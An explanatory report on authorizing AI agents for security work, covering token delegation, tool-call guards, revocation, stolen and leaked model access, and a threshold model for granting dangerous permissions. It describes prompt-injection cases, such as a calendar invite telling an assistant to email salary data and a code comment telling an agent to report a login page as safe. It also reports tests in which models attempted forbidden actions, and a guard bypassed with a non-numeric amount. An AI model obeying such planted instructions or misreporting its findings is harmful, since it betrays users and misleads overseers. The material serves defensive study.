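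However, naming the parties doesn't narrow the permission. Jones and colleagues require a service to decide from the token's main fields and the current actor alone, and treat earlier actors as "informational only". If the platform forbids attack tools but the token permits them, a service that follows the standard can't refuse on the grounds that the platform appears in the history. The authorization server therefore has to work out, at each exchange, what both the platform and the existing token permit, and write the result into the new token. The standard allows this but doesn't require it. *Bounded Agents* (2026) also notes that token exchange records a chain of delegation without making the permission shrink along it.

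Combining requests in one token can also grant more permission than the agent needs. Under the standard, a token that lists several permissions and several services allows every permission at every service. Suppose the agent needs to search the live login page for flaws but confirm them only on the test copy. One token for both jobs would also let it try the flaws on the live page, where real employees are logging in, so it needs a separate token for each job.

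Tokens also have to pass between companies, from the payroll company to the platform and then to the AI company. McGuinness (2026) argues in the draft standard *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications have the parts for this but no consistent way to represent the acting party across different kinds of token. The AI company could therefore receive a valid chain and still fail to interpret it.

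### What agent software checks by default

When an agent uses tools, the software that runs it can check each action against the permission. Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code of specific versions of three popular packages to see whether anything in them checks the values in a tool call, such as the account that will receive a payment, before the tool runs. Two of the packages, LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, are libraries for building agents. The third, the Stripe Agent Toolkit, connects agents to the payment company Stripe.

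All three platforms let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but none of them checks by default whether a particular call with particular values is allowed. In one demonstration, LangChain received a fixed instruction, standing in for a manipulated model's output, to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. The account number had the right format, so LangChain made the change on a simulated payment system. A similar demonstration worked with LlamaIndex.

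How much this matters depends on how often models attempt such calls. In a companion test of 27 models in a closed environment, Mellafe Zuvic hid instructions that presented a forbidden action as part of the user's task. Twelve cheaper models attempted the action in 60.3% of cases on average, and 15 flagship models did so in 18.9%.

His remedy, ScopeGate, applies five rules outside the model:

1. The tool must be on an approved list.
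2. Restricted values, such as account numbers, must be on approved lists too.
3. Any amount of money must be within a limit.
4. Actions with lasting effects need a unique key, which prevents accidental repeats.
5. ScopeGate refuses everything else, including any call that causes an error.

It blocked the payout change. It also blocked all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it and all 29 unauthorized calls from an attacking model that could see why earlier calls had failed. A fault in an earlier version had let one of the prepared attempts through. The attacker entered "not a number" as the amount, and that value isn't greater than any limit.

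ScopeGate wrongly refused none of ten harmless calls in the main test. That sample is too small to show that ScopeGate rarely refuses harmless calls, because a system that wrongly refused a quarter of them would still allow all ten about 6% of the time. Mellafe Zuvic also wrote the defence and most of the tests. The finding about the three packages is stronger, since anyone can check the code. That finding doesn't mean that every product built on them is unsafe, because developers can add their own checks.

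One of his conditions, which bears directly on the overlap rule, is that the limits must come from a person or from records the model can't influence. If the agent wrote the limits of its own task after reading a malicious file, the attacker could influence them.

### Passing permission between agents

Mellafe Zuvic studied one agent calling its tools. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) examines chains of agents and assumes that an attacker controls everything the model writes. It derives eight requirements from four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent tricked into seeking wider permission, and a compromised sub-agent that holds more permission than its task needs.

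They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent and inspected the code of two other agent frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen. They also read the authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Their ratings, with token exchange for comparison, were:

| Requirement | LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen | MCP | Token exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace permission back to a person | No | Partly | Yes |
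| Narrow permission at each step | No | No | Partly |
| Tie a token to its rightful holder | No | Partly | No |
| Use short-lived tokens | No | Yes | Yes |
| Replace keys automatically | No | Partly | No |
| Make revocation take effect promptly | No | Partly | No |
| Keep a tamper-evident log | No | No | Partly |
| Decide outside the model | No | Partly | No |

The frameworks' poor ratings are less serious than they look, because none of the three is presented as an authorization system. The MCP ratings are also uncertain, because elsewhere in the paper Dantuluri and Sundi give MCP no credit for replacing keys or for revocation, and partial credit for its logs. The most important result for a chain of agents is in the second row, where nothing gets a full "yes". Of the nine standards they reviewed, only macaroons and a similar token called Biscuit fully provide narrowing, and both fail to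 meet other requirements, such as replacing keys.

Dantuluri and Sundi then combined the missing parts in a broker of about 160 lines of code. It issues a narrower token at each step, ties the token to the agent that receives it, and checks every tool call. In 2,000 simulated chains, a compromised sub-agent that had inherited an ordinary bearer token could take all 8,100 actions in the environment, compared with an average of 1.5 with the broker. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds.

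The gap between 8,100 and 1.5 comes largely from the design, because one sub-agent got permission for everything and the other only for its task. The more useful finding is that the figure of 1.5 stays the same as the environment grows. The researchers didn't test the broker with a live model or connect it to any of the frameworks. They also work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they haven't released the broker's code. They acknowledge that an attacker who can present the identity of the token's rightful holder still gets through.

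### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

Limits on the task can also restrict the harm a hidden instruction causes. Surapani and colleagues describe an assistant asked to summarize a user's meetings for the week. One invitation contains a request to send the user's salary details to an outside address. If the assistant obeys, it tries to look up the salary and send an email.

A check outside the assistant can stop both actions without recognising the text as malicious. The user asked for a calendar summary, so the task doesn't include access to the salary database or permission to send email. The overlap rule is enough to stop them here, even though the user could look up their own salary.

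Checking is harder when the task includes the dangerous action. If the user had asked the assistant to answer the invitations, it would need to send email, and the check would have to trace where the recipient's address came from, as AgentCap does. Surapani and colleagues compare several places to put the check. The program that runs the agent can track where each value came from, but the agent may find a way to call the email service without going through that program. The agent can't bypass a check in the email service itself, but the service receives only a valid token and an outside address.

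The AI company is in much the same position as the email service. It receives a request for a working exploit from a platform whose customer has a grant. The platform may know that the idea came from a file the agent had just opened. If the platform passed that fact along, the AI company could apply stricter rules or ask the engineer to confirm, though it would have to trust the platform's account of the source. A confirmation message would have to include the target and the origin of the request, because the engineer couldn't make an informed decision from "Allow this action?" alone.

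Like AgentCap, these checks do not stop an instruction that changes only what the agent writes, such as a code comment telling it to report that the login page is safe.

### Withdrawing permission during a task

An agent may work for hours, and the engineer's permission can end before the agent finishes because the test period expires, she changes jobs, or the AI company withdraws the grant. Agents can also use up the permission themselves. If it allows ten tests, two sub-agents could each stay within that limit but together run twenty. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) includes past actions and shared limits among the things a system must track.

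Token exchange doesn't solve this. Jones and colleagues explain that an exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so cancelling the engineer's token doesn't automatically cancel the sub-agent's. Short lifetimes help only partly, because each exchange can extend access. For example, each token might last 15 minutes from its exchange, and the engineer's permission might end at 14:00, just after the platform has obtained its token. Shortly before 14:15, the platform can exchange that token for one that lasts the agent until almost 14:30. The agent can then do the same for the sub-agent, which keeps its permission until almost 14:45. If no token can outlast the one it came from, all access ends by 14:15.

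Dantuluri and Sundi's broker goes further and refuses any token whose parent has been revoked. This is simplest when one organisation runs everything. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that an organisation loses this control once its agents share an environment with other companies' agents. The payroll company can cancel the engineer's role, but the sub-agent runs on the platform's servers, so the platform and the AI company both have to receive the cancellation and act on it.

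Surapani and colleagues propose a test of whether an agent loses access when a user withdraws permission. A user lets an agent query a database for an hour but withdraws permission after 45 minutes. Queries before then should succeed, and a query at minute 50 should fail even if the agent has kept a copy of its credentials. The system also needs a rule for a query that is already running at minute 45. If the model is writing an exploit when permission is withdrawn, the safest rule is to stop it mid-answer, because nobody can recall a finished program.

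Stopping everything at once can cause damage. For example, the sub-agent may have switched off a protection on the test copy to confirm the flaw, and stopping it then would leave the protection off. The sub-agent should keep a narrow permission to switch the protection back on, or a person should do it.

A token can also expire while the engineer still has permission, because the task took longer than expected. The agent should then pause, tell her which token has expired, and continue once she has renewed it, rather than carry on under ordinary safeguards.

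## Misused permissions, and how to weigh them against wrongful blocks

Even if the engineer's grant reaches every safeguard and every platform labels her requests correctly, someone can still use the grant to do harm. This can happen in four ways:

- A thief copies her login or API key and sends requests as her.
- Someone with legitimate access shares it or sells it.
- A verified person uses their own grant to attack somebody.
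- An honest user's agent follows a stranger's instructions, as with the malicious code comment.

These threats need different defences. Stricter sign-in rules keep a thief out of the engineer's account, but they don't hinder a verified attacker, who signs in correctly.

### Stolen and shared access

AI accounts are worth stealing even without a grant. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes sellers who offer leading models at discounts of up to 90%. Kirk's team at Okta, which sells sign-in software, examined one batch of data stolen from 5,871 infected computers and found thousands of working session tokens for large technology and AI companies. A session token keeps a person logged in, so a thief with one can skip the password and any second check.

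Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that suspected members of the extortion group ShinyHunters used one company's stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. It also reports that a French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The thieves took all of these keys from customers' systems, not Anthropic's. A stolen key lets the thief use the model for free and makes the attack look like the key owner's work. If the key came from a workspace with a cyber grant, the thief would also face looser filters.

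A hijacked session can lead to stolen credentials. In another of Anthropic's cases, a Russian-speaking criminal stole an AI vendor's keys for several AI providers by planting instructions in the vendor's automated testing system. The criminal used similar techniques to attack about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but did not succeed in reaching it.

The best-known case of shared access involves Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic withheld from the public in April 2026. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), a handful of people in a private online forum got access on the day Anthropic announced the limited release. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (2026) reports that the group relied partly on the access of one member, a contractor for Anthropic.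 They used the model regularly, though reportedly not for cyberattacks, and still had access about two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems.

Monitoring for dangerous requests may not catch a group like this, because an unauthorized user's harmless questions look the same as an authorized user's. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at about 40 companies probably had access. He also concluded that China must already have the model, but this was a guess. In September, Anthropic said it had found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos and no attempts to copy its abilities, though it could have missed some.

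### Credentials that do not show intent

One of the extortionists in Anthropic's report claimed to have collected bug bounties (payments for reporting flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies this person had also broken into. Anthropic invites bounty hunters to apply for Defense Access. A record of bounty payments is good evidence of skill and some evidence of honest work, but if the claim is true, this person had such a record and was also extorting the companies that paid.

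The biology cases in the same report are harder to judge. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and better evade the immune system. Such work can help design vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. The application presented the researchers as civilians but placed the work at a military institute, so Anthropic investigated further. It found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

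The report describes four other cases, in which researchers worked on bird flu, relatives of smallpox, venoms and toxins. The users had hidden their locations, and several had obscured the purpose of their work. None had gained access through a programme for verified users. Anthropic describes them as working scientists and does not claim that they intended harm. It withheld their names and countries, partly because it was unsure of their aims, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

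Classifiers confined the bird flu researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which mostly gave clerical help. But they let most of the toxin work through, because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons and this was research on new compounds. Anthropic concluded that "the only safe way" to offer its strongest biology abilities is through programmes for trusted users.

That conclusion goes further than the cases support. Verification would have usefully revealed where these people worked, but a virologist at a credible institute would probably pass a professional credential check. Even a sincere answer about purpose might be wrong. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of employees believed their research was basic or defensive.

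### What each control stops

The table gives a rough judgement of how the main controls affect each threat.

| Control | Stolen access | Shared or resold access | Verified attacker | Hijacked session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware security key | Mostly | Partly | No | No |
| Seven-day API key | Shortens it | Shortens it | No | No |
| Workload identity | Mostly | Partly | No | No |
| Address allowlist | Mostly | Partly | No | No |
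| Sender-bound token | Mostly | Partly | No | No |
| Seat limit | Fewer targets | Fewer sharers | Fewer people to check | Fewer targets |
| Background check | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Data retention | Helps detection | Helps detection | Helps detection | Helps detection |

Most of these controls protect the credential. Only the last three help against an attacker who has passed verification, and none of them prevents a hijacked session. Preventing that requires limits on the task itself.

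### Hardware keys

A hardware security key is a small device that signs a user in to the genuine site with a secret that never leaves the device, so a fake login page can't collect it. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) announced stricter sign-in rules in April and made them compulsory from June 1 for individuals using its most permissive cyber models. OpenAI later added a hardware key to the requirements. The deadline was September 1, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, but OpenAI later extended it to October 1 for existing users.

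The price of the keys is a minor drawback compared with the risk of being locked out. The Next Web's *OpenAI now lets you lock your ChatGPT account with a hardware key* reported that a pair cost $68 through OpenAI's partner. OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* explains that the setting turns off passwords and recovery by email or text message. Someone who loses their sign-in devices must enter a saved recovery key and wait 48 hours. If they have lost the recovery keys too, they may lose the account permanently, and support staff can't restore it.

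This strictness matters because a thief who could persuade support staff to reset the account wouldn't need the hardware key. Users also have to sign in more often, because shorter sessions limit how long a stolen session token works. At launch, OpenAI let organisations simply attest that their own sign-in system resists phishing, so it relies on their word, whereas it checks an individual's device.

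### Shorter-lived API keys and workload identity

The engineer's nightly script can't touch a hardware key, so it needs another kind of credential. Until December 15, 2026, Anthropic allows API keys in Defense Access workspaces only if they expire within seven days. A seven-day key stolen at a random moment would work for another three and a half days on average. The ShinyHunters affiliates would have lost their stolen key within a week, instead of using it for three weeks. But Anthropic also describes an intruder who went from one stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours, so a seven-day key could still leave enough time for a serious attack.

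The engineer's company has to replace the script's key every week, and the script fails if someone forgets. Anthropic's *Authentication* says the person who created a seven-day key gets a warning email one day before it expires.

From December 15, Defense Access will not allow API keys at all. For the two higher tiers, Anthropic's instructions conflict: applicants must attest that they replace API keys every seven days, but the setup steps require API keys to be off. Anthropic recommends workload identity instead, which lets a program prove what it is without storing a permanent secret. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes the process:

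1. The cloud service that runs the script gives it a signed statement identifying the program.
2. The script sends the statement to Anthropic, which checks the signature and compares the contents with a rule that the payroll company has set up.
3. Anthropic returns an access token, which by default lasts no more than an hour.
4. The software gets a new token before the old one expires.

A thief who copies the token has much less time to use it, and nobody has to remember to replace a key. However, anyone who can make the cloud service issue false statements can also get tokens, so the arrangement is only as secure as that service. During the changeover, if the old API key is still in the script's settings, Anthropic's software uses it instead of the new method. Independent researchers may find workload identity harder to set up than companies do because it needs an outside service to confirm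 the program's identity, though GitHub's automation service can do this.

### Sender-bound tokens

API keys and workload identity tokens are both bearer credentials, which work for whoever has them. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, set out a standard way to tie a token to one sender. The standard is also known as RFC 9449, and it works like this:

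1. The engineer's program creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and can show the public key to anyone.
2. When it asks for an access token, it sends the public key and a signature made with the private key. The server ties the token to that public key.
3. With every request, the program sends the token and a new signed proof. The proof covers the web address, the type of request, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the token.
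4. The receiving service checks the signature, confirms that its key matches the token's, and rejects the request if the details are wrong.

A thief who copies the token can't sign a proof without the private key, which the program can keep in protected storage. Also stealing an old proof helps little, because each proof works for only one address and a short time. The service can also require each proof to include an unpredictable value that the service has just sent, so an attacker can't prepare proofs in advance.

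The protection fails if hostile code runs inside the engineer's own program, because that code can make the program sign. Fett and colleagues write that there is probably no feasible defence against this at the token level. An agent that obeys a malicious comment creates the same problem, because it sends the stranger's request through the engineer's program with a valid token and a valid proof.

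The basic proof also doesn't cover the body of the request, which contains the prompt, so it shows which program sent the request but not who thought of it. A contractor's friends can't use a copy of the token, but the contractor can still run their requests on the same computer.

### Limits on places and people

By default, OpenAI accepts requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved networks, a restriction called an address allowlist. Anthropic offers one as an option. An allowlist suits the nightly script, which always runs from the same place, better than it suits a penetration tester who works at clients' offices and must first connect through the company's network.

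Seat limits reduce the number of people who could leak access. Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then:

| People with access | Chance of a leak in a year |
|---|---|
| 25 (the Specialized Access limit) | 2.5% |
| 75 (the Red Team Access limit) | 7.2% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, but the calculation supports Lindner's view of the Mythos release. These limits apply to each organisation separately, so the total risk still grows with every organisation Anthropic approves. In a large security team, the limits also leave qualified testers without access.

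Background checks, which Anthropic requires for its two higher tiers, can reveal a past conviction or a false employment history but can't predict a first offence. Anthropic's threat report describes a spying operation in which two operators were university students, one of them a former intern at a security company. An ordinary check might have found nothing against them. The checks also take time and expose employees' private lives to their employer. Anthropic asks organisations to attest to the checks, so their quality depends on the employer.

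Data retention works differently, because it lets the AI company look back over many requests. One request to test a login page is ambiguous, but a month of requests to test unrelated companies' login pages is much less so. Retention also helps an investigator find out what a thief did with a stolen key. But the customer has to leave sensitive material with the AI company, which for the engineer would include working exploits for flaws that her company hasn't fixed yet. A breach of those records could give an attacker the same kind of material the safeguards were supposed to withhold.

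### When to honour a request

No set of controls reduces the chance of misuse to zero, so a company has to decide how much risk to accept. Let *B* be the benefit of answering an honest request and *H* the harm of answering a malicious one. If *p* is the chance that this request is malicious, the expected value of honouring it is:

> (1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *H*

Blocking it has a value of zero, since nobody gains or loses. The company should therefore honour the request when:

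> *p* < *B* ÷ (*B* + *H*)

For a program that proves a flaw in a login page, misuse might do 10 times as much harm as honest use does good, which would make the limit 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. For an attack on a power grid, misuse might do 500 times as much harm, which would make the limit 1 ÷ 501, or about 0.2%. These ratios are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

A credential helps by changing *p*. Suppose one in ten people who send a certain request mean harm. Verification accepts 90% of the honest people and 5% of the attackers, who steal a credential, borrow one or qualify for their own. Among 1,000 senders, 810 honest people and five attackers then have a grant, so the chance that a verified sender means harm is 5 ÷ 815, or 0.6%.

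| | Chance of misuse | Harm 10 times the benefit (limit 9%) | Harm 500 times the benefit (limit 0.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified sender | 10% | Block | Block |
| Verified sender | 0.6% | Honour | Block |

For the less dangerous request, verification lets 810 honest people get an answer instead of a block, but it also helps five attackers. The net gain is 810*B* − 50*B*, or 760*B*. Another 90 honest people fail the check and stay blocked, and a fault in the verification process can add to their number, as one at OpenAI did in August. For the more dangerous request, the same five attackers would do 2,500*B* of harm, far more than the benefit to everyone else.

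A stricter check on applicants could in principle bring the most serious requests under the limit. It would have to admit no more than about 1.6% of attackers while still accepting 90% of honest applicants. But checking applicants can't reduce the risk from hijacked sessions. If one in 200 requests from verified accounts follows a stranger's instructions, *p* is at least 0.5%.

The formula also shows why a credential can't establish intent. The 0.6% describes the whole group, and the engineer gets the same figure as the five attackers because they all have the same credential and send the same request. To tell them apart, a safeguard needs information that differs between them, such as the owner's consent to the test or a history of attacks on other people's systems.

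*p* also changes when a company changes its rules, because attackers will put more effort into getting a grant that unlocks more. Anthropic already reports that some groups look for restricted models through vendors, outside evaluators and trusted access programmes. A company that measures little misuse under a mild tier therefore can't assume the same rate under one that unlocks more.

### The case that verification is too weak

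Some critics think the companies grant dangerous permissions too easily. Helton, the researcher whose approved account produced ransomware in April, wrote that Anthropic's verification "wasn't exactly robust". He compares these programmes with the rules that make banks identify their customers, learn what each customer normally does and examine risky customers more closely. He also asks whether safeguards that don't work would protect the AI company in court.

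Anthropic has since separated its tiers and asked for more evidence, so part of this criticism is out of date, but some of the requirements are still modest. A penetration testing firm can meet the evidence requirement for Red Team Access with one recent public credit for finding a flaw, although it must also pass business verification and attest to its security controls. That seems adequate for work in which misuse would do 10 times as much harm as good. When the ratio is closer to 500, the critics have the better argument, because even a check that stops 95% of attackers isn't enough.

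Anthropic seems to partly accept this, since it reviews Specialized Access more strictly and forbids some work in every tier. But one approval still covers a team for many tests. For the most dangerous work, it would be safer to approve each test separately, get consent directly from the system's owner, and have a second person confirm the target. This would be slow, but few people need to do such work, and most of them plan it well in advance.

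### The case that blocks mainly hurt defenders

Other critics object that the restrictions fall on people who follow rules. Helton's harmless question about Git is a small example. After the Mythos incident, Qiaeru wrote in a personal blog post, *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key*, that "a forbidden model is mostly forbidden to people who ask". An attacker can also use an open model, whose weights anyone can download and run without the developer's filters or account checks. On this view, waiting for approval delays engineers without delaying intruders.

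The threshold formula can account for this objection if *H* counts only the extra harm that the restricted model makes possible. If an attacker could do 80% of the damage with an open model, an *H* of 10*B* falls to 2*B*, and the limit rises from 9% to 33%. An unverified sender with a 10% chance of meaning harm would then get an answer.

But the engineer can use the same open model. If it gives her 80% of the benefit, *B* shrinks by the same proportion as *H* and the limit stays at 9%. The objection therefore holds only if attackers can switch models more easily than defenders. They probably can, to some extent. The engineer may need her employer's permission to use a new model, and she has to protect the company's code, while an intruder has neither problem.

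How much attackers lose by switching is less clear. Anthropic found that users took some requests its models refused to other developers' more permissive models, which supports the critics. But attackers still steal Claude keys, and one tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased model. They would have less reason to do this if open models served them equally well, although a stolen key also saves them money and hides their identity. In the bird flu case, the researcher ended up with much weaker help, which suggests that a block can reduce harm even when the user continues elsewhere.

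The critics' argument is strongest for common defensive work, where the extra harm is small and many people need help, and weakest for abilities that only the restricted models have. Other models may gain those abilities, so a company should recalculate its limits when a comparable open model appears. Otherwise, engineers will still need permission for work that any intruder can do with the open model.
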